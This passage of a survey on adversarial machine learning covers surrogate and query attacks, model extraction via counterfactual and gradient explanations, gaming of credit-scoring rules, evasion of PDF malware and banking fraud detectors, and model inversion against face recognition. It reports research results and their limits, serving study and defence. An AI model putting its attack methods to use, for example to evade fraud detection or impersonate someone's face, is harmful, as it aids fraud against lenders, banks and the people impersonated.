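Attackers can combine a surrogate with direct search, most simply by designing several inputs on the surrogate and submitting them to the original one at a time. If each input had a 35 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a surrogate that is wrong about one input is often wrong about similar ones.

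An input that narrowly fails on the original can also be a starting point for a search. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a test on ResNet-50 in which the attacker saw only the model's output label and sought a particular one. Starting an existing search method from an input designed on a surrogate reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the attempts succeeded within 12 queries, so a minority of difficult cases raised the average.

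Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use the surrogate throughout the search. Like RayS, their attack looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. In each round it tries small turns in random directions and notes whether each one brings the boundary nearer. After q such tests on an image with d values, the estimated best turn has an expected cosine with the true one of about

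√(2q / πd)

For an input with 150,528 values, a gradient estimated from 100 queries has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the original model's true gradient, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,400 queries. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the original's could therefore replace about 2,400 queries in one round of the attack.

But the attacker has to weight this hint correctly. By the formulas of Ma and colleagues, the combined cosine is only 0.03 if the hint counts as just one more test among 100, compared with 0.10 with ideal weights. Their better algorithm uses a few extra queries to measure how good the hint is and weights it accordingly, so a misleading surrogate does little harm. They report that their approach needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods in tests on two standard image collections.

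### Train or attack?

When queries are limited, each one used to improve the surrogate leaves one fewer for attacks. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) treats this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The attacker has two options. "Attack" earns a reward if an input designed on the surrogate fools the target, and "train" earns one if another labelled example helps the surrogate predict the target's answers more accurately.

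Before each query, AMEBA chooses between attacking and training. It draws a random estimate of each option's success rate, based on that option's record so far, and picks the option with the higher estimate. If attacking has worked 6 times out of 10 and training 2 times out of 10, the estimates centre on about 0.58 and 0.25. AMEBA therefore usually attacks, but it still trains occasionally in case training has become more useful.

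With 1,000 queries against a spam filter built from decision trees, AMEBA produced 395 successful inputs. The best strategy that switched from training to attacking at a fixed point produced 245, and a real attacker would not know the best point in advance. On wine-quality data, AMEBA led by only 241 to 230. Part of its advantage may also come from the set-up, because the fixed strategies took their extra training examples from the same 900 inputs they were trying to alter, while AMEBA had a separate supply and could save all 900 for attacks.

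On the same spam filter, 78 to 84 percent of AMEBA's attempts transferred, compared with 89 to 94 percent for the best fixed strategy. AMEBA still had more successes in total because it made more attempts. This approach suits a spammer with hundreds of messages, but not someone who will be in trouble after a few rejections.

### When the copy is worth building

Suppose that training a surrogate takes 2,000 queries and two thirds of the inputs designed on it succeed on the original, while direct search takes 50 queries per success. After training the surrogate, the attacker needs an average of only 1.5 queries per success, so this method takes fewer queries in total from the 42nd success onwards. A broker who files applications for hundreds of people might therefore build a surrogate, but the loan applicant, who found the best application in 25 queries, has no reason to.

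A surrogate is easier to justify if the attacker can get it without querying the target, as with Magika's published model or a classifier trained on similar public data. Then even one input that also works on the target can make the surrogate worth using, particularly if the attacker wants a specific label, because direct search for one often takes thousands of queries. A surrogate also helps when rejections could harm the attacker, because most of the failures happen in private.

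Direct search works better than transfer when the attacker can't build a model that resembles the target. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who could query Gmail's scrambled version of Magika directly succeeded more often than one who relied on copies. Query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), because the attacker can correct mistakes along the way. An attacker who relies on transfer alone finds out whether the surrogate was good enough only after trying the input on the target.

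## What can be learned from people, documents and explanations?

The loan applicant in the earlier example found the best application in 25 queries, but they already knew which three entries the lender's model used. Attackers can often learn facts like this without querying the model. The number of queries saved varies widely from fact to fact.

Suppose the form has 20 entries and the applicant doesn't know which ones count. Testing each of the other 17 once at a high value and once at a low value would add 34 queries, more than the whole search took. These tests can also mislead, because clearing the card balance is not enough for approval on its own. An applicant who tested one entry at a time would conclude that the balance is irrelevant, although it has the largest weight. A list of the model's features removes the need for the extra queries and shows that the balance counts.

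A hint about the range of a single entry helps less, because binary search already needs few queries. If an employee mentions that people in the applicant's position usually need an income between 6 and 7, the search over income takes 4 queries instead of 8.

Knowing the approval threshold mainly helps an attacker who can see scores. An applicant who learns that the model gave them a 14 percent chance of repaying doesn't know how far they are from approval until someone mentions that the cut-off is 50 percent.

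An attacker who knows the vendor's name may not need a surrogate. If the same company supplies several lenders, the attacker may be able to query another customer's copy of the model, or buy one. Nasr and colleagues fooled Gmail's file-type model far more often using the published model than using a single retrained copy. Knowing the retraining schedule helps an attacker decide when to search, because an accepted input found just after an update will probably work for longer than one found just before the next.

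Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found that companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. They also found that researchers often assume attackers have more information and more queries than companies allow. The survey covered only the access that companies give deliberately, and an attacker without such access has to rely on people and documents.

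### Forms, officials and insiders

People can see from an application form what the organisation wants to know, and they may adjust their answers. In an Indonesian study cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, because they wanted to appear less wealthy.

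In Colombia, local officials learned how a social programme determined eligibility, so nobody had to query a model to find out what counted. Manipulation then reached an amount equal to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget, according to Camacho and Conover. There were anecdotes of people hiding their assets and borrowing and lending children.

In the O'Reilly article, Hall points out that many company insiders, including employees, consultants and contractors, can get at training data with little oversight. Hall was concerned that they might corrupt the data, but the same access would let them read it or pass it on. Hall also recommends that companies document their models' known and anticipated weaknesses. This is sensible, but an attacker who obtained that document might not need to query the model.

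One of Hall's proposed checks is to run the model on the company's own staff and contractors and look for unusually favourable predictions. That might catch an insider who used the knowledge personally, but not one who sold it.

Other people learn parts of the rule through their ordinary work. A broker who submits hundreds of applications sees which ones succeed. Support staff explain refusals to customers, and sales staff describe a product's data sources to potential buyers. Attackers of two security products used an antivirus company's product documents and scores left in e-mail headers.

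Public advice is also plentiful, though not necessarily good. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues found that more than 50,000 websites seemed to contain the phrase "hack your credit score".

### What a refusal letter gives away

Organisations also disclose information about their models because the law requires it. US lenders must give declined applicants specific reasons or tell them how to request them. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them.

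Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that their card balance is too high and their income too low. The applicant now knows which two features to change and in which direction, though not by how much. They can test clearing the balance with one query, then search over income with 8 more. This finds the same best application as before in 9 queries instead of 25.

A counterfactual explanation is more specific. It describes a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as "you would have been approved with an income of 6.6". This gives the applicant a point on the decision boundary without the 8-query search over income.

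How much else a counterfactual explanation reveals depends on how the lender chooses the counterfactual. If the lender picks the approved application with the smallest total change, the applicant learns the best application immediately. If the lender picks the closest one by straight-line distance, the suggested application has an income of 3.92, a balance of 0.53 and 1.55 years at the address, which are changes of +0.92, −1.47 and +0.55. In a linear model, the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so these changes are proportional to the weights. The applicant can therefore get the ratios between the weights, which took 25 queries to find, from one explanation, and the suggested application shows where the boundary lies.

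*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that a few well-chosen queries can recover a linear model exactly if the explanations are exact. But a real lender would probably round the numbers in its explanations, rather than advise an applicant to spend another 0.55 years at their address.

### Training a surrogate on explanations

For more complex models, attackers can add the counterfactuals to a surrogate's training data. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) defines this kind of attack and tests several versions. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, gives the main results. On census data about people's incomes, a surrogate reached about 93 percent fidelity after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its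 own. Even without that knowledge, the attack could outperform an ordinary extraction attack with eight times as many labels and knowledge of the full distribution. It worked better still when the target returned several different counterfactuals for each input.

Counterfactuals can also distort a surrogate. Suppose the lender declines an income of 3 and returns 6.6 as the counterfactual. A surrogate trained on only these two points might put the boundary halfway between them, at 4.8, and approve applications that the lender would decline. The DualCF attack avoids this by also requesting a counterfactual for 6.6. The lender would return a declined income close to 6.5, so the attacker has a point just on each side of the boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) also proposes ways to correct the shift in the surrogate's boundary.

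Decision trees can be even more exposed. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that exactly recovers trees and random forests if each counterfactual is the best one in its neighbourhood. In many settings, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier attack that traced a tree's branches.

Other explanations show how sensitive the score is to each feature. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations that return the gradient. For the loan model, the gradient is the list of weights (0.5, −0.8 and 0.3), so an attacker can learn all three with one query.

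In a neural network built from ReLUs, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The jump is proportional to that unit's weights for all the features, so an attacker who sees gradients can measure those weights together, while one who sees only scores has to measure them one feature at a time. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can recover a network with one layer of h such units using a number of gradient queries that grows as h log h. With labels only, the number grows at least as fast as h times the number of features. For 100 units and 784 features, the formulas give about 460 and 78,400 queries, ignoring constant factors.

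In one set of experiments, a surrogate for a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. Each gradient contained 784 numbers, one per pixel, so the attacker still received a lot of information from those 10 queries. For larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten.

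Less detailed explanations can be much less useful to an attacker. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, lists of important features helped the attacker copy a logistic regression on medical data with 100 queries, but the same approach failed on images when the explanations rated individual pixels. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies changed the attack method along with the explanation, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

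### Other people's explanations

An attacker can also use explanations that an organisation gave to someone else. For example, a broker could collect clients' refusal letters and learn the rule without submitting any more applications.

These letters may also reveal facts about the customers. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues that uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The attacker submitted their own inputs to learn how the features related to the explanations, then used other customers' explanations to work out those customers' data. The attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It was more reliable at recovering the features that mattered most to the model, which are the ones someone would need to impersonate a favoured customer.

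### Paying people to fool a model in Kenya

People can learn part of a decision rule from a refusal letter. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested what happens when people learn the whole rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. Digital lenders use similar apps to turn calls, texts and other habits into credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what a model predicted about them.

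They first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

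The researchers used these measurements to design a rule that anticipates gaming. They assumed that each further change in a habit takes more effort than the last, so a person changes it by

change = β / c

where β is the reward per unit and c measures how quickly the effort grows. The standard rule for predicting income added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With c estimated at 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, a typical participant would make 1.3 more calls and send 11 fewer texts a week. The gaming-resistant rule subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, so the same participant would send only 3 fewer.

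The researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Gaming therefore mixes up what the model is meant to measure with how good people are at gaming. The researchers could simply adjust for gaming if everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings a week to participants it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose which rule to use and whether to disclose it. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that people found decimals confusing, so the disclosed formulas used amounts such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls. Participants could also move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

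People who were not shown the rule often guessed wrong. Those asked to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates were imprecise. Across all targets, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4 percent when it was disclosed.

The table shows how much the weekly payments typically differed from what the researchers would have paid using each person's true characteristics.

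| Condition | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23 percent. Switching to the gaming-resistant rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 percent. When nobody had a reason to game, the resistant rule was about 2 percent less accurate than the standard one.

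These percentages are rough. The standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, and an earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), gave 17 and 6 percent instead. The rules were also weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of ordinary explanations. Participants received the complete formula and a calculator, and the researchers had discussed with them how to change various behaviours. A refusal letter that gives two reasons is far less helpful. On the other hand, participants could earn only a few dollars a week, while a professional fraudster would have much more to gain.

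### Should the rule be secret?

People who know why a model rejected them can check whether the decision relied on an error, such as a wrong income figure. Disclosing how a model works also lets outsiders check it without reconstructing it, as Rudin and colleagues had to do with COMPAS. An explanation can help people qualify honestly. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card is better able to repay a loan, so the lender benefits too.

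Companies object that disclosure makes decisions less accurate, and the Kenya experiment supports this objection. *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary of the project by Columbia University's development policy centre (CDEP), notes that this problem discourages efforts to make algorithms transparent. Making explanations safer can also make them less useful. For example, an explanation that lists several realistic alternatives helps an applicant choose a practical way to qualify, but it also helps an attacker copy the model.

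The harm from disclosure depends largely on which features are disclosed. A lender that checks payslips can tell people that income matters with little harm, but telling them that texting counts against them invites gaming, because anyone can send fewer texts without becoming better able to repay. A lender could use only features that affect repayment, but Björkegren and colleagues note that such restrictions can make predictions less accurate.

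Secrecy can also hurt the lender. Researchers in strategic classification study how to design rules for people who will change their behaviour in response. Suppose the lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 2, but everyone can add 0.8 to their score by moving 1 unit of card debt to an account the lender can't see. The lender therefore raises the threshold to 2.8. If everyone knows the rule, the lender makes the decisions it wanted. Applicants with a true score of 2.3 move their debt, reach 3.1 and are approved, while those with a true score of 1.5 reach only 2.3 and are rejected.

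If the lender keeps the rule secret, an applicant at 2.3 may be declined because they don't know that card debt matters, while one at 2.1 with a well-informed broker will be approved. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) call the extra error from hiding such a rule the "price of opacity", and they identify conditions in which disclosing the rule leads to more accurate decisions.

Those conditions don't seem to have held in Kenya, where the gaming-resistant rule had a smaller error when hidden. But the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target. A lender can't keep its applicants ignorant in this way. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. After working out the lender's algorithms, the fraudster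 took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

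## How does the attacker turn this knowledge into evasion or impersonation?

An attacker who knows roughly where the decision boundary lies can submit an input that only just crosses it, which is the easiest form of evasion. The attacker can also submit an input deep inside the accepted region, usually by copying a profile that the model already accepts, which is impersonation.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has comfortably approved a customer with an income of 6.5, a card balance of 0.5 and eight years at the same address. The declined applicant can make the smallest change that wins approval, make a larger change to leave a margin, or copy this customer's details.

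| Application | Income, balance, years | Score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entries | 3, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest change | 3.4, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Smallest change plus a margin | 4.4, 0, 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Copied customer | 6.5, 0.5, 8 | 5.25 | 12.0 |

The smallest change fails if the lender raises its threshold from 2 to 2.1. The copied profile would still be accepted after almost any adjustment, but the applicant has to falsify five times as much.

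An applicant who knows the weights can gain some safety with less effort than copying a whole profile takes, as the third row shows. Copying makes more sense for an applicant who doesn't trust their understanding of the model, or who expects a separate check for unusual applications. It also requires only the details of one approved customer, so the applicant never has to learn which entries counted.

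The smaller lie is easier to support with evidence. The applicant could pay off the card, so a credit report would confirm the zero balance. They would then have to invent only $400 of monthly income. The impersonator needs payslips for more than twice their real salary and proof of seven years at an address where they didn't live. A lender that checks any of the three entries could discover the fraud.

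If the lender checks nothing, the copied profile looks more ordinary, because it belongs to a real customer. A single application at exactly 2.0 isn't suspicious either, since some honest applicants will score close to the threshold. But a broker who sent in hundreds would create a visible cluster, and so would many copies of one profile.

### One formula for both strategies

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, combined the two strategies. They considered detectors whose score g(x) is positive for inputs that the detector rejects as malicious and negative for those it accepts. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

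g(x) − (λ/n) × (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ), while keeping d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The first term, g(x), moves the input towards the accepted side and keeps pushing it further after it crosses the boundary. Biggio and colleagues chose this because a defender can adjust the threshold slightly to stop an input that barely crosses. If the attacker can't see the target's score, they use a surrogate's score instead.

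The second term rewards resemblance to the attacker's n legitimate examples. Each k measures how close x is to one of them. It equals 1 if the two are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, for instance as exp(−distance / h), where h sets how quickly it shrinks. The weight λ sets how much resemblance counts, and d_max limits the total change to the original input.

For example, suppose the attacker has one legitimate example, h is 2, and two candidates are within the limit. The first scores −0.6 and is at a distance of 8 from the example, so its k is 0.02. The second scores −0.4 and is at a distance of 2, so its k is 0.37. With λ = 0, the attacker picks the first candidate because its score is lower. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.62 and −0.77, so the attacker picks the second.

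The second candidate can be the better choice because a model's score is most reliable near its training examples. Far from all of those examples, training does little to constrain the score, so a surrogate may accept an input that the target rejects. An attacker who stays close to legitimate examples makes larger changes, but the input is more likely to work.

Biggio and colleagues first showed the effect on handwritten digits, by altering a 3 until a model classified it as a 7. The result barely resembled a 7 when λ was 0, and looked like a mixture of the two digits when λ was 10.

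They then attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by how often certain keywords appeared. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords, but linear detectors, which work like the loan model, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions of the keywords with the most favourable weights. Here the resemblance term made the attack less successful because it led the attacker away from the most direct route.

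Neural networks at first seemed much more secure. Their scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. The resemblance term gave the attack a direction, and the networks were then much easier to evade. A designer who had tested only the attack without this term would have overestimated the networks' security.

### The altered input still has to work

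In the PDF experiment, the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing an object can corrupt the file. Attackers are limited to feasible changes, which are changes they can actually make and that leave the input able to serve its purpose. For example, a malicious program still has to run, a spam message has to convey its offer, and a fraudulent payment has to reach the fraudster.

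A change can be infeasible for different reasons. A negative card balance can't exist. The applicant can't enter a false balance if the lender gets the figure from a credit bureau. Asking for a ten-dollar loan might win approval, but it wouldn't give the applicant the money they need.

Research on images mostly avoids these problems, because any small adjustment to the pixels still produces a picture. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) explain in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* that small adjustments fail for computer programs because a single misplaced byte can break the whole file. They replace numerical adjustments with a list of operations known to be safe for the type of input, and search for the best combination. For spam, these include inserting words common in legitimate mail and misspelling suspicious ones. For Windows programs, they include filling parts of the file that the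 operating system ignores.

The choice of operations also affects how much work an attack takes. Demetrio and colleagues describe an earlier method that sometimes broke the program it altered, so the attacker had to run every version in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

### A PDF detector attacked in 2014

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tested both strategies on PDFrate, a public website that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest with 202 features. The researchers could reproduce 135 of these from published descriptions and change 68, about half of which they could increase but not decrease. They changed the features by adding content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted.

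The researchers altered 100 malicious files, nearly all of which PDFrate had scored at 100 percent. In the mimicry attack, they made 30 versions of each malicious file, each copying the modifiable features of a different legitimate file. They used their own classifier to pick the best version and submitted only that one. The other attack applied the formula from Biggio and colleagues to a surrogate that, unlike PDFrate, was not a random forest.

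An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median score to 42 percent with mimicry and 34 percent with the formula. Adding the original training data lowered the median score with the formula to 29 percent. An attacker who knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier got 28 percent with mimicry. The extra knowledge helped much less than knowing the features, even though the surrogate built without the original training data classified only 61 percent of that data correctly. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

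Šrndić and Laskov also showed that testing an attack on feature values instead of real files can be misleading. PDFrate's designers had simulated an attacker who gave the most important features random values typical of legitimate files, which severely reduced the detector's accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real files with those values, the attack hardly worked. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and changing one often altered others. For one file, their own attack set the target values to a negative file size and an author field with no characters. The author field ended up with 11 characters because other features counted the letters and digits in it.

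The study is now mainly of historical interest. PDFrate was a research system with published features and public training data, and the attacked version was apparently never retrained.

Surrogates still work well on newer models. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and newer models that classify a row of data by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. The surrogates agreed with their targets on about 98 to 99 percent of inputs. In one test on network traffic, the attack's changes fooled XGBoost 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.1 percent for random changes of the same maximum size. Against one of the newer models, random changes worked almost as well as the attack's when larger changes were allowed, so a high success rate there mostly reflected a fragile model. The experiment let every feature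 change freely, and according to the paper, real network traffic might not be able to produce the altered rows.

### Why a payment is harder to alter than a picture

An attacker can change each pixel in an image independently of the others. But a bank's fraud detector usually combines each payment with the customer's history to calculate features such as the number of payments in the past day, their total and average.

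Suppose a customer has made one payment of €100 today, and a fraudster sends €2,500 from the same account. The daily count is now 2, the total is €2,600 and the average is €1,300. An attack designed for images might set the count to 1, the total to €2,600 and the average to €300, but no payment can produce that combination. The fraudster also can't erase the €100 payment.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues considered what an insider could do by writing such features directly into the bank's system (*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, 2020). The most successful standard attack designed for images had a 99 percent success rate against the model it was developed on, but only 16 percent of the altered records fooled another model.

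*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes further obstacles for someone using stolen cards. It divides a payment's features into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount, those the fraudster knows but can't change, such as the card type, and those the fraudster can't see, such as the card's past payments. The same amount may therefore succeed with one card and fail with another. The fraudster also can't practise, because every query is a real payment, and if it is refused they may lose the card.

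Fooling a fraud detector is in some respects easier than fooling an image classifier. Investigators look at only the most suspicious payments, so the fraudster doesn't have to make changes too small for a person to notice. The fraudster also has no original payment to preserve and can choose any amount worth stealing.

These conditions also favour impersonation over building a surrogate. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a surrogate generally needs examples labelled as fraudulent or genuine, which are hard to get. Impersonation needs only genuine payments, which make up most of almost any sample of card payments, so the attacker can do without labels.

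### Experiments on bank data

In 2018, Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguised frauds as a customer's normal behaviour, and confirmed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks were feasible (*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*). In 2020, Carminati, Santini and colleagues compared six detectors and four levels of attacker knowledge.

It used about a million real online-banking payments from two periods, 2012–13 and 2014–15. The bank had removed known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones with the help of its experts. The simulated attacker had taken over customers' accounts and usually knew roughly a month of each victim's history. The attacker controlled only the amount and timing of each payment, tested each one on a surrogate, and sent only those the surrogate accepted.

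The table shows the results when the attacker aimed to make five payments of €15,000 from each account. The second column gives the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector missed in earlier tests. The other columns give the share of the attacker's payments that got through, depending on what the attacker had.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Older data only | Detector's training data | Detector's list of features | Full knowledge |
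|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 59% | 65% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 87% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10% | 84% | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 88% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75% | 75% | Not tested | 100% |

The active-learning system combined a random forest with feedback from analysts, and Banksealer was a system that the bank actually used.

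The second column is needed to interpret the others. The attack raised the random forest's misses from 4 to 62 percent. Logistic regression already missed more than half of ordinary frauds, and Banksealer missed nearly all of them, so the attack accounts for less of their high evasion rates. The researchers had left Banksealer on the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious.

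As with PDFrate, partial knowledge made little difference. An attacker with the detector's own training data did no better than one with an older dataset. Full knowledge guaranteed success because the attacker could test each payment on an exact copy of the detector and send only those certain to pass. Against the random forest, the active-learning system and Banksealer, the fully informed attacker sent less than half as many payments as the attacker with only old data, but could send more against the other three detectors. Against the random forest, the fully informed attacker stole about €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million taken by the attacker with only old data, who tried more payments and accepted some refusals.

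The attacker also has to avoid being noticed at all. With old data, about 62 percent of individual payments evaded the random forest, whether the attacker planned five large payments per victim or twenty of €2,500. Yet the detector caught at least one payment in 68 percent of the attacks with large payments and in 93 percent of those with small ones, because each extra payment was another chance to be caught. Carminati and colleagues conclude that a real criminal would find the method very risky against a good detector.

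Other limits of the experiment probably favoured the attacker. Both datasets came from the same bank, so the surrogate learned from similar customers. Banks rarely release such data. Lunghi and colleagues add that an attacker who needs malware on each victim's device can't operate on the same scale as one who buys stolen card numbers.

FRAUD-RLA, the method Lunghi and colleagues propose, needs neither the payment history nor a training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each stolen card, the program takes the known features as input and chooses values for those it controls. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, then adjusts its choices for the next card. Since failed attempts use up cards, the program is designed to maximise the number of successes over the whole campaign instead of searching for a perfect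 payment first. Lunghi and colleagues report that it was effective on three datasets and against two detection systems.

### Building the rules into the attack

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that card payments altered to fool one fraud model also fooled a model with a different structure. But the attack still fails if an altered payment breaks a rule that the bank checks first.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much those rules matter. One of their datasets contains loans from the company Lending Club, whose records have to satisfy a formula for the monthly instalment:

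instalment = A × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where A is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1 percent a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to $320 and leaves the other entries alone, the record is impossible.

When Zeng and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on a neural network and then discarded the impossible records, an average of only 3.7 successes remained. They then changed the attack to recalculate the loan instalment after every step, and got 2,071 valid successes. When they also stopped it from changing fields that a borrower can't control, the number rose to 2,832.

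The less restricted attack fooled the model about as often as the restricted one, but 27 percent of its successes broke other rules. The restricted attack probably did better because it could not change some of the fields where those violations occurred.

Restricting the attacker had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. The ordinary attack produced no valid successes there, partly because it created records such as a card that was part Visa and part Mastercard. Repairing the invalid categories during the attack gave an average of 93.7 successes, but the average fell to 4.3 when the attacker could change only the fields under their control. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied mostly on information the attacker couldn't alter.

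These figures are for an attacker who knows the model completely. They also count any changed prediction as a success, including one that turns an acceptable loan into a rejected one, which no borrower would want. The attack limits how far each number moves, but not how hard the change would be to make. *CaFA* (2025) addresses part of this problem by searching for changes that satisfy a database's rules and take little effort.

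Whether the loan applicant succeeds depends on where the lender gets its information. If the lender takes the balance from a credit bureau and the applicant can't afford to pay off the card, the smallest change that would still work is to claim an income of 6.6. The applicant then has to invent $3,600 a month instead of $400, and a payslip check would stop them.

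## How can model inversion produce a face or voice that passes as someone else's?

To pass a face recognition check as another person, an attacker needs an image that the system accepts as that person's face. A photograph from social media might work. An attacker who has no photograph, or doesn't know what the person looks like, can use model inversion to make the image from the system's outputs.

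The method depends on the type of system. A face classifier has a fixed list of people and returns a score for each. A matcher turns each photo into a template, a list of several hundred numbers that describes the face, and accepts the photo if its template is similar enough to the one stored when the user signed up. A matcher can enrol a new user without retraining, and *DiffMI* (2025) notes that face recognition systems increasingly work this way. Most research on model inversion has attacked classifiers.

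### The image with the highest score

Against a classifier, the attacker looks for the image x that maximises

log p(x) + λ × r(x)

The attacker looks for the image x with the highest score ln p(x) + λr(x), where p(x) is the probability that the target model gives to the chosen person, r(x) measures how realistic the image is, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate looks like static, with p = 0.99 and r = −5, and another looks like a face, with p = 0.80 and r = −1. The attacker picks the static if λ = 0, but if λ = 0.1, the static scores −0.51 and the face scores −0.32, so the attacker picks the face.

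The 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues left out the realism term. It started from a black image and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the model's score for the target person fastest. The target models were a simple classifier without hidden layers and two small neural networks, all trained on seven black-and-white photos of each of 40 people. For one network, the attack also removed noise from the image and sharpened it at every step, a crude way to keep it looking like a face.

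To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare each one with photos of five people. The workers could pick one of the five or answer that the person was not there. For the simple classifier, 75 percent of the answers were correct, and workers identified the person up to 87 percent of the time when the person was among the five. Random guessing would give about 17 percent. The researchers also reported close to 95 percent for "skilled" workers, but they counted workers as skilled only if at least 75 percent of their answers were right, which raises the figure. Reconstructions from the two neural networks were blurrier, and workers did worse with them.

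That version of the attack used the model's exact gradients. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate them, which takes about two queries per pixel at each step, or 20,600 for one of these small images. Against the simple classifier, the attack took about six steps and still worked well. Against one of the neural networks, it took about 3,100 steps, or some 64 million queries. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that attacking either network this way would take 50 to 80 days.

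### Searching only among plausible faces

The 2015 method failed on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep networks that recognised 1,000 celebrities. The target networks assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but the images looked like meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier almost never recognised anyone in them. There are far more ways to arrange pixels than there are faces, and many of the arrangements that score highly are not faces.

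Zhang and colleagues therefore restricted the search with a generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture. They trained it on public photos of other people, alongside a second network that learned to tell real photos from generated ones. The attacker then searches for the z that maximises

log p(G(z)) + λ × r(G(z))

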